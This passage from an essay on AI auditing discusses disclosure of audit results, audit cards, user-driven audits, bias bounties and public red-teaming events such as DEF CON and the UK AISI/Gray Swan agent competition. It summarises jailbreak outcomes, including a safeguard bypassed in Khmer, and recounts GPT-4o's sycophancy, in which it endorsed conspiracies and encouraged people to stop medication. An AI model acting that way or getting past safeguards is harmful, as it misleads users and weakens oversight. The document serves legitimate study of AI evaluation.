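### Amazon's objections and the government's test

Amazon attacked the follow-up in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon said the researchers had tested an outdated version and had not stated what confidence level they used. It also said they had confused facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, with facial recognition, which matches a face to other photographs of the same person. Amazon had tested its newest version on more than 12,000 images from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it classified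 gender.

Error rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only answers in which its software was more than 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to the higher one. In Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied to Amazon that software can be confident and wrong, and that some customers still use old versions.

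Amazon was right that facial analysis and facial recognition are different, and *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticised journalists for confusing them. An error in guessing someone's gender doesn't show that the software will mistake that person for someone else, but it was a good reason to check whether it would.

Before the two audits, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had made only a limited comparison of demographic groups. Its 2015 report on gender classification compared men with women and people from ten locations, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. NIST went much further after the audits. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports the agency's tests of 189 face recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between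 groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference. According to the report, people had wrongly cited the gender classification studies as tests of face recognition, and NIST did this work to look for similar effects in face recognition.

NIST's results don't settle the argument about Amazon's product, which Amazon had said nobody could download to test elsewhere. Still, a small public audit of one task had helped prompt a much larger official test of a more important task.

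### Four things an auditor can publish

Buolamwini and Gebru could publish freely because an error rate for darker-skinned women is of little use to a criminal. Frontier auditors have to be more selective. It helps to separate four things that they might publish or withhold:

| What | Danger in publishing it |
|---|---|
| That an audit took place | Almost none |
| The verdict | Usually small, but larger if it reveals a safeguard that is still broken |
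| The method | Varies: the number of attempts is harmless, but a technique for defeating safeguards is not |
| The hazardous detail, such as a working attack or laboratory instructions | High |

Auditors may also need to keep their method secret because a developer that obtains the test questions can train its model on them, and later scores will then mean little. Raji and Buolamwini published their results but kept their test portraits from the companies for the same reason.

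Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers keep an entire audit secret, because an unannounced audit under a confidential contract leaves no public record. If only favourable audits are published, readers will get a misleading picture even if every report is accurate.

Evaluators sometimes publish verdicts that rest on confidential evidence. METR did so in its critical review of Anthropic's risk report, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own cyber range results for OpenAI's models. But Apollo Research's doubts about its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 became public through Anthropic's system card.

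Developers can also control which details are published. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. That category is much broader than dangerous information and can include a trade secret, an embarrassing decision or a fact the company hasn't announced. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders who rely on public information can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

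Trade secrets deserve some protection because a developer loses money if a rival learns how it trains its models, but a leaked attack could hurt people who have nothing to do with the company. Auditors could therefore label each redaction "hazard" or "commercial", and a regulator could apply a stricter test to the commercial ones. At a minimum, the company should not be able to remove the audit's verdict by calling it commercially sensitive.

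### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in someone else's software. If they publish immediately, criminals can use the flaw before the company repairs it, but if they tell only the company, it may do nothing. Under coordinated disclosure, the researchers report the flaw privately and give the company a set period to check and repair it. They then publish the flaw, even if the company objects, and they name the company and say how it responded.

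Gender Shades deliberately followed much the same steps, treating bias as a software defect. Northeastern University's auditors gave pymetrics a similar grace period.

This approach suits failures of frontier safeguards. Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past a developer's filter for biological weapons. The developer can repair the filter on its own servers, and the evaluator can then publish that the filter failed and how long the repair took. Attacks developed on one model can work on others, so the evaluator should warn other developers before publishing anything about the technique.

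Dangerous knowledge is harder to handle than a software flaw, whose description becomes much less useful to criminals once most users have installed the repair. If a model produces instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, they remain dangerous even after the developer stops the model from giving them, so no waiting period makes them safe to publish. And if a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't repair the copies. In such cases, the evaluator can still set a deadline for publishing its verdict while permanently withholding the hazardous details.

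The company and the evaluator will sometimes disagree about which details are hazardous. The company understands its system best but also has the most to hide. A government institute with its own specialists could review the disputed passages, as long as it had not taken part in the audit.

### Does secrecy remove the pressure?

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public only a summary or a redacted report, while directors and sometimes regulators read the full one. They point out that companies already share sensitive information on controlled terms with potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and financial auditors.

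Supporters of public oversight can reply that Gender Shades worked because customers, journalists and competitors all saw the results. Directors who receive a bad report in private can delay fixing the problem without losing customers. Naming several companies probably added pressure, since each had reason to worry that its rivals would improve first. Earlier researchers who hid the vendors' names, or audited only one company, could not create that competition.

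Evaluators can redact dangerous details and still put public pressure on companies, because comparing companies requires only their names, the verdicts and enough of the method to make the verdicts credible. For example, a table could show which developers' safeguards withstood a standard two-week attack without describing any successful prompt. A greater obstacle is that evaluators usually test one developer's model at a time, on terms agreed with that developer. To create competition, evaluators would have to run similar tests on several developers' models and publish the results together.

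Publishing how well each developer's safeguards hold up gives developers a better incentive than ranking their models by dangerous ability. A high error rate for darker-skinned women in a bias audit embarrasses a company, but a high score on hacking tasks may impress its customers.

Deciding how much of the method to publish is harder than deciding whether to publish the verdict. Outsiders could assess Amazon's objections because both sides had described at least part of what they tested. If a frontier developer complained that a secret test had used an old model or unrealistic settings, readers could not check the complaint. An auditor who withholds the test questions should therefore publish the model version, settings, number of attempts and time allowed.

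Public pressure may also be too slow. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months to release improved versions, longer than the usual gap between major frontier models. For an urgent danger, a regulator who can read the full report and order a change would be more useful than a newspaper story. Publicity is better suited to lasting problems, such as a developer that repeatedly releases models with weak safeguards.

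### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard statement of the context behind an audit's results. It could be a separate document or part of a system card. Auditors would explain their choices, assumptions and limitations, and report on six subjects. The paper scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive):

| Subject | What the card would state | Average score |
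|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background, anonymised if necessary | 0.75 |
| Scope | What they tested and why, and when the findings expire | 1.25 |
| Method | How they ran the test and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
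| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can seek corrections | 1.10 |

The scores measure how much each report disclosed, not how good the testing was. OpenAI's January 2025 system card for its o3-mini model gave at least minimal information on every subject except integrity. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, from the same month, covered only scope and method, both minimally. Independent evaluators' reports had gaps too. METR's January 2025 update scored 2 for limitations and review, but 0 for auditors, access and integrity. None of the 20 reports described what would make its findings obsolete.

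Access and integrity, the two worst-reported subjects, are also among the safest to publish. A criminal gains nothing from learning that a developer chose the auditor, supplied free computing credits and allowed three weeks for the work. So fear of helping attackers can't explain most of these omissions. Confidential contracts may explain some, and one person interviewed for the paper also mentioned lack of time and a belief that technical details were enough. Governance frameworks hardly help, since only 2 of the 21 examined in the paper call for information about access and resources.

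Auditors who test how much a model helps with biological weapons could publish a nearly complete audit card. They could state that two of them were microbiologists, that they tested a named version with its safeguards off, and that they made five attempts at each of 200 questions. They could give their verdict and its uncertainty, and say that the verdict would expire if the developer trained the model further. They could also report how many passages the developer asked them to remove and how many of those requests they disputed. They would have to withhold the questions, the model's answers and any technique that made the model more helpful.

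Filling in a card takes time that small evaluators may not have, and *Audit Cards* acknowledges that readers can't easily verify the information on a card. An auditor could claim full access when the developer had chosen every document. A regulator or second evaluator with the unredacted report could check the card against it, which would take much less work than repeating the audit.

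## Harms that ordinary users find after release

Audit cards describe planned tests, but ordinary users find other faults by accident after a product is released. In 2021 Shen and colleagues gave the name "everyday algorithm auditing" to cases where users notice a harmful pattern in normal use, compare notes, test the pattern together and press the company to change it. The participants may have no explicit or shared goal, as *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) points out, so nobody decides in advance what the audit covers.

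### How users tested Twitter's photo cropping

From 2018 Twitter cropped the photographs in people's timelines with software that predicted where people would look first and centred the crop there. In 2020 some users noticed that the crops seemed to centre on white faces more often than Black ones. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes how users then ran test images through the software, built on each other's results and posted evidence both for and against the bias.

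Twitter first replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). It explained the testing on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. For each pair of groups, it had run 200 trials, each time putting two faces in one image in random order and recording which one the software picked. Twitter admitted it should have published this method when it introduced the software, and promised to give users more control over cropping.

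A larger test, which the company reported in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), found a 4 per cent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people. This appears to mean the software picked the white face about 54 per cent of the time. At the usual level of statistical significance, a test with 200 trials would detect a preference that small only about one time in five, so the original test could easily have missed it.

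The users were wrong about some things. They had posted examples in which the software chose men over women, but the larger test found that it favoured women by 8 per cent. They had also posted crops centred on women's chests or legs. In the test, only about 3 in 100 images of each sex were cropped away from the head, and those crops fell on things such as the number on a sports shirt. The users had found a real problem that the company had missed, but it took a systematic test to separate it from coincidences. Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photographs, and later held a prize competition to find more faults in the software.

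### Why users find what experts miss

DeVos and colleagues studied how 23 people from varied backgrounds search for bias. In hour-long interviews, the participants thought aloud while they looked for bias in Google Images. Most then kept a diary for 14 days, recording anything online that might come from a harmful algorithm. Finally, small groups met to discuss some of the diary reports.

The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searches. Personal experience strongly influenced what people noticed. A plus-size participant saw that pictures of a "group of people" lacked larger bodies. Another, who had searched online when a child in the family was being assessed for autism, could explain how results that mostly showed wheelchairs and canes might mislead a family.

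Experience could also mislead participants. Some expected a bias, found little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that it was there. Two people searched for "beautiful woman" and disagreed about whether the results showed different races. Only 77 of the 160 reports described a problem as both algorithmic and harmful, so anyone who collects such reports has to sort them. Discussion helped with the sorting. For example, one group considering a complaint about YouTube's recommendations asked what the person had searched for before and whether they had personalised advertising switched on.

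Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. They built a tool that lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI, lay testers found the problems experts already knew about and others nobody had flagged.

Users of a popular chatbot can also find rare failures because there are so many of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that happens once in a million conversations would reach about 500 people every week, though an auditor's random sample would probably miss it. But the failure becomes known only if some of those 500 people recognise it and tell someone.

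### Whose complaints go unheard

Many people never report the harms they find. One participant in the DeVos study wondered whom to write to, another wouldn't go out of their way to find someone to tell, and a third said that reports to Facebook and Instagram had no effect. Even a study that pays people for reports can miss part of the public. Nobody who volunteered for the DeVos study described themselves as very conservative, and half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who completed the form.

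A count of complaints therefore depends on both how often a group suffers harm and how readily its members report it. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of a lender's applicants and suffers harm at twice the average rate, but is only a third as likely as applicants overall to report a given harm. Its share of the complaints will be 20 per cent × 2 × ⅓, or about 13 per cent. That is below its share of applicants, so someone reading the complaints would think the group suffered less harm than average.

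*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how complaints can be evidence that a system harms one group more often than average, even if that group is also readier to complain. The test divides the group's share of complaints by its share of users to get a ratio, *β*. If the group reports harm at most *b* times as readily as the average, its true rate of harm is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, if a group makes up 20 per cent of applicants and 35 per cent of complaints, *β* is 1.75. If its members are at most 1.25 times as ready to report, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average applicant.

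The test can run continuously as complaints arrive. On real mortgage and vaccine data, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, with only a fraction of the data researchers had originally used to find them. But whoever runs the test has to estimate *b*, which the complaints don't reveal, and know each group's share of all users. A lender may know this about its applicants, but an outsider collecting complaints about a chatbot probably won't. Because the test looks for groups that complain unusually often, it would never flag the quiet group in the first example.

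### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the complaints that followed, in which users posted examples of the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication.

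OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, which it described afterwards in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Check before release | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model to judge its behaviour | Some said it felt slightly off |
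| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts because the trial users liked it. Users' approval had probably also helped cause the sycophancy. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

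By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, since it had not announced this one in advance.

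Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on X (formerly Twitter) helped prompt this quick response by showing how many people had the same complaint. This is plausible, but OpenAI says it was monitoring internal signals as well as user feedback, so the public posts may not have been decisive.

A slower and more serious harm was harder to deal with. That spring, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises involving spiritual delusions, which ChatGPT appeared to have caused or encouraged. Many of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them, and reversing it could not fully resolve them. Posts like these cannot establish how common such crises were, or whether the chatbot caused them. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that individual stories also put less pressure on a company than thousands of people making the same complaint.

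OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said it would give this use more weight in its safety work. It said this use had been less common a year earlier. But a later analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which Dai, Raji and colleagues cite, found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support had grown substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but could not have told how many users it involved.

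### Turning complaints into evidence

Several public databases record harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor collects news reports from around the world. Most entries are news events, such as a police force using banned face recognition software, and they involve many different systems. Researchers can count the events by type, but they learn little about how a particular model tends to fail.

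In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a coordinated way to report flaws in AI models, with a standard worksheet and a sample procedure for handling reports. This would make individual reports easier to act on. Dai, Raji and colleagues want a further step, aggregated individual reporting, in which whoever runs the system would combine reports about one product over time and act when a pattern emerged.

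Two American complaint systems show the difference it can make when officials look for patterns across reports. Officials who monitor reports of vaccine side effects look for effects that are reported unusually often. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, researchers analysed the reports and found that the extra risk seemed limited to younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that the database has prompted.

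Who runs the reporting system also matters. A developer knows when it changed its model and can fix a fault directly, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body can publicise a fault or go to court, but may know little beyond what users tell it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected data from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

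*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that communities can run themselves. Users submit a ChatGPT conversation and note what they wanted, how it went and how satisfied they were. A community can change the questions to suit its concerns. In a two-week pilot, 26 university students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194.

The students' average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but by their account 23 per cent of the conversations failed. In one of these, a student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of enthusiasm could therefore mistake frustration for satisfaction.

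The students chose which conversations to submit, so these figures don't measure how often ChatGPT fails students in general. The researchers also counted a failure only if the student's note or rating suggested one, which leaves out errors that the student believed. They told students not to submit sensitive conversations, which was a reasonable way to protect privacy but means the pilot could hardly have detected the kind of crisis that people described on Reddit. A system meant to find such harm would need stronger privacy protections, and would have to accept reports from friends and relatives, since a person with a delusion may not recognise it.

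### Where complaints come too late

Everyday auditing worked for the April update because many people experienced the fault, could see it in an ordinary conversation and could show it to others. OpenAI could also restore the old version within a day. Frontier developers can expect users to find other faults like this, and a safety auditor could ask for the complaints and check whether the developer's tests now cover the reported faults. But some people who took bad advice that week may have suffered lasting harm, so complaints are a poor substitute for testing even in this case.

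Waiting for users to report the worst harms is unacceptable. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the first confirmed harm may be an epidemic, and withdrawing the model will not stop it. Users also need a private way to report some of what they find. Twitter's users could safely share every test photograph, but publishing a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot would help attackers.

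Complaints also miss harms that the user doesn't object to. A rejected job applicant has a reason to complain about a hiring tool, but a criminal who gets useful help with a cyberattack has good reason not to report it. People may also enjoy an answer that harms them, as the trial of GPT-4o suggests. In both cases, users could rate dangerous behaviour highly, so the developer would need to look for misuse in its own records and auditors would need to test for it.

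The public cannot complain about a model it has never used. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. The first outside warning may then come from a victim, as OpenAI says happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face alerted the company. Inside a company, only its own staff can do the work of everyday auditors. They may notice an agent behaving oddly long before it harms an outsider, but they need somewhere to report it without fearing for their jobs.

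## Bias bounties and public red-teaming events

In a bounty, a sponsor opens a system to outsiders, tells them what kinds of fault to look for, scores their entries and pays for the best ones. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, came across its flattery by accident, and nobody had promised to act on what they posted. Companies have long offered "bug bounties" for security flaws in software. A bias bounty rewards evidence that a system treats groups of people differently. At a public red-teaming event, many people attack AI models under similar rules, usually for points and prizes.

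A sponsor can attract far more testers through a bounty or public event than it could employ, and it can record everything they try. But the sponsor also chooses the system, the rules and often the judges, much as HireVue and pymetrics helped set the scope of their own audits.

### Twitter's 2021 challenge

By the summer of 2021, Twitter had confirmed its users' suspicion that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces, and had begun to phase the software out. It then invited outsiders to look for other faults. Entrants received the model that predicts where people will look in a picture and the code that uses the prediction to crop it (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties, could enter between 30 July and 6 August.

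Four judges scored the entries against a rubric. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, said that writing the rubric was the hardest part, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Researchers had classified the harms that algorithms can cause, but had rarely broken them down into specific items and given each a value. Scores under Twitter's rubric depended on the type of harm (such as stereotyping), how much damage it did and how many users it affected. The rubric covered both harm from ordinary photographs and harm that someone could cause deliberately with a specially made image.

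Twitter paid $7,000 in five prizes. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, who generated artificial faces, altered their appearance and checked which versions the model ranked highest. This is the paired test from the CV studies, with faces in place of names. The model gave higher rankings to slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* (2021) describes other winning entries. One found that the model almost never picked a person with white hair in group photographs, and another found that it treated memes in English differently from memes in Arabic script.

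Twitter's published tests had covered only race and sex. Within about a week, outsiders had added age, weight and language. This is good evidence that a varied crowd will test ideas a company's staff have not thought of.

The challenge is much weaker evidence that companies will act on what a crowd finds. Twitter had already removed most of the software, and it told ZDNet that the aim had not been to find further changes to its product. It promised to use the lessons in its internal work, but fifteen months later it eliminated the team that had run the challenge. Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, took up the idea and announced a series of ten bias bounties. Its *Insights* lists one on accessibility that ran in October and November 2025.

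The Algorithmic Justice League, whose researchers include Buolamwini and Raji, studied bug bounties to draw lessons for bias bounties. It found that the websites that run bounties usually let the sponsor keep findings secret, and that their business models tend to make them favour the sponsor. It also noted that a company needs staff and procedures to sort and act on reports, or it will pay for findings it cannot use.

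### Eight chatbots at DEF CON

In August 2023 Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village held a much larger event, supported by the White House, at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names the eight companies that supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers hid which model belonged to which company.

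Participants had 50 minutes per session to attempt any of 21 challenges, and could come back for another session. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. When people thought they had completed a challenge, they submitted the conversation for grading. ITPro Today reported how often the submitted attempts succeeded:

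| What the participant tried to get from the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Faulty arithmetic | 76% |
| An invented place described as real | 61% |
| False information about US law | 45% |
| Unequal answers caused by overcorrecting for bias | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

People submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so these percentages don't show that the models got three-quarters of sums wrong. According to the slides, people submitted 6,384 conversations, well under half of the total. They also picked their own challenges. The most popular, extracting a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations, while overcorrection drew 191. Even a large crowd can therefore do little testing of some subjects unless the organisers steer people towards them.

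Grading was difficult too. One participant got a model to say that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this counted as valuing one group of people over another (CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*). A rubric written in advance reduces such disputes but cannot cover every answer.

The organisers' report, published in April 2024, mainly concluded that people can mislead a chatbot without meaning to, as *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (Iyengar, 2024) recounts. For example, when someone asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, the model said that Qatar had large reserves of high-quality ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

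### Was it a publicity exercise?

The Irish Times' *When hackers descended to test AI* (2023) reports that a few of the hackers who took part called the event essentially a photo opportunity, although they also thought that involving the companies would help keep the technology secure. According to the organisers, Anthropic had used 111 people to red-team its model and OpenAI about 50 for GPT-4. The article also reports Chowdhury's argument for the event, which was that with so few testers, analysts struggled to tell a one-off mistake from a fault that required a structural overhaul, and that a large and varied group was more likely to find hidden flaws.

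The publicity was useful because it took the White House's involvement to persuade the companies to lend their models. But the companies also obtained terms that made the results less useful. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". The published conversations do not identify the company behind each model, so no company faced the kind of public comparison that *Gender Shades* had made possible. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra filters, according to the report's summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

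The results were also late. Fortune (2023) said to expect them around February, but they took almost eight months to appear, long enough for a developer to have released newer models. The companies could have seen the report earlier, because the organisers sent it to all their partners for review. Google and Cohere, which had supplied models, employed some of the report's five authors, though the authors say they did the analysis independently.

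The event's main benefit was probably to public understanding. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such an exercise as a great way to teach people why AI needs better testing, but treats red-teaming as only one phase of that testing.

### From single prompts to written reports

The organisers of the next year's event asked for more than a single bad answer. Over two days, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024, *To Err is AI*). The institute published deliberately lofty claims about what the model could do. To win money, a participant had to write a "flaw report" with evidence that the model did not meet one of these claims.

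Under the rubric, judges considered whether the flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained only one example of a known kind of failure. A single failure might be chance, so a pattern across many prompts is stronger evidence of a fault in the model.

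During the event, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. They then received so many examples of people getting past the model's filter that at the end of the first day they stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer who had benefited from the $50 awards was frustrated by this change, but then learned to collect systematic evidence and won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. The prizes averaged about $15 per participant, so most people earned almost nothing.

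The institute responded to findings immediately. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The documentation could be read as supporting that use, so the institute changed it to rule that use out. The change may protect a careful lawyer, but the model could still give the same advice to anyone who asked. A similar disclaimer about weapons would be useless, because a criminal would ignore it.

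While processing the reports, the judges also discovered that they had connected the model's safety filter more permissively than they intended. None of the documents given to participants would have revealed this, which is a good reason to test a complete system instead of relying on a description of its parts.

The 2024 format suits bias audits better than audits of dangerous abilities. McGregor and colleagues were right to demand a pattern, because a bias auditor needs one. But if a frontier model produces complete and accurate instructions for a weapon, a safety auditor should take that seriously without waiting for a second example.

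Both kinds of test need a clear statement of what the model is supposed to do. DEF CON's first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report on the conference's findings, said that public red-teaming of AI models was not possible because such documentation was fragmented and inadequate, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. "Not possible" is too strong, since the 2024 participants found real flaws, but they could do so only because the institute had written down claims for them to test.

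### Governments as sponsors

Singapore's government used the same method to look for failures that English-speaking testers would miss. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence in November 2024 (University of Tokyo, *Event Report*, 2024) and held another round in 2026. In one 2026 test, participants tried to make a model reveal protected information. IMDA (2026) reports that they needed 58 techniques and 1.09 hours in English but succeeded on the first attempt in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

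This is one result, but it shows why breadth matters even more in safety testing than in bias testing. While a hiring tool that works badly in Khmer mostly harms Khmer speakers, a safeguard that fails in Khmer could help attackers anywhere, because they can choose whichever language works.

The UK AI Security Institute has sponsored a much larger competition. For a month in the spring of 2025, the institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, invited the public to attack AI agents built on 22 language models. Participants tried to get the agents to engage in 44 specific harmful behaviours. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and shared $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2025).

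That is a success rate of about 3.4 per cent per attempt. As in any red-team exercise, the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, and it understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep trying and learn from each failure.

The prize money was less than Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a single frontier audit, though this comparison leaves out the cost of running the competition. The month-long competition also gave participants time to learn, which a 50-minute session at DEF CON did not. But a public competition suits faults that people can safely demonstrate to strangers, and some of the most important safeguards protect information that nobody should reveal publicly.

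### Bounties for weapons safeguards

Frontier developers have offered their own bounties for getting past safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would make its ChatGPT agent answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set. People had to apply, and those accepted had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Vetting and secrecy are reasonable here, since a winning entry may contain dangerous instructions or, in cyber work, a working attack. But they also remove much of a bounty's value. A developer that admits only established specialists is unlikely to recruit the student who would think of trying Khmer. And if the secrecy agreement covers every finding, entrants cannot tell the public that the safeguard failed. As in coordinated disclosure, a developer could keep the prompts and answers secret and still publish how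 many people took part, how long they spent, how many succeeded and how quickly it fixed the fault.

The number of participants, the hours they spent and the reward offered matter most when nobody succeeds. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype filter. It had offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Anthropic then opened a revised version, which refused fewer harmless requests, to the public for about a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a single general method.

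The later result shows how little a failed search can establish about the next version, or about what a different group of people might try. It does not prove that anyone could have broken the prototype, because the two versions differed. A smaller example comes from DEF CON 2023, where one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. By the rough 3/*n* rule, this suggests a success rate below about 0.5 per cent. But that limit applies only to that trick against the 2023 models, which participants were breaking in other ways at the time.

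### What a sponsor should promise

A developer can copy Twitter's practice of publishing the scoring rules before anyone enters. For a weapons safeguard, the rules should specify how complete and accurate an answer has to be to count as a failure. Otherwise the developer could decide that an embarrassing entry falls just short. The judges in 2024 came mostly from the model's developer and an organisation that worked on its safety programme, which was acceptable for an experiment with an open model. A frontier developer should let outside specialists decide disputed entries, particularly if a confidentiality agreement prevents the entrant from appealing to the public.

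The sponsor should also promise to answer each accepted report by a set date and say whether it has fixed the fault, plans to fix it or accepts the risk. Awarding a prize or thanking the person who reported the fault doesn't commit a company to do this. An auditor could then retest a sample of the reported fixes, as Raji and Buolamwini retested face analysis software, and check whether the same fault remains in other languages or products.

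Problems with the choice of target are harder to solve with a promise. Twitter ran its bounty on software that it was already abandoning, and a frontier developer could likewise run a generous bounty on its public chatbot while using a more capable model with weaker safeguards internally. Entrants would have no way to know about the internal model. An auditor with inside access could compare the systems that have been through a bounty with those in use, and ask the developer to explain why any were left out.
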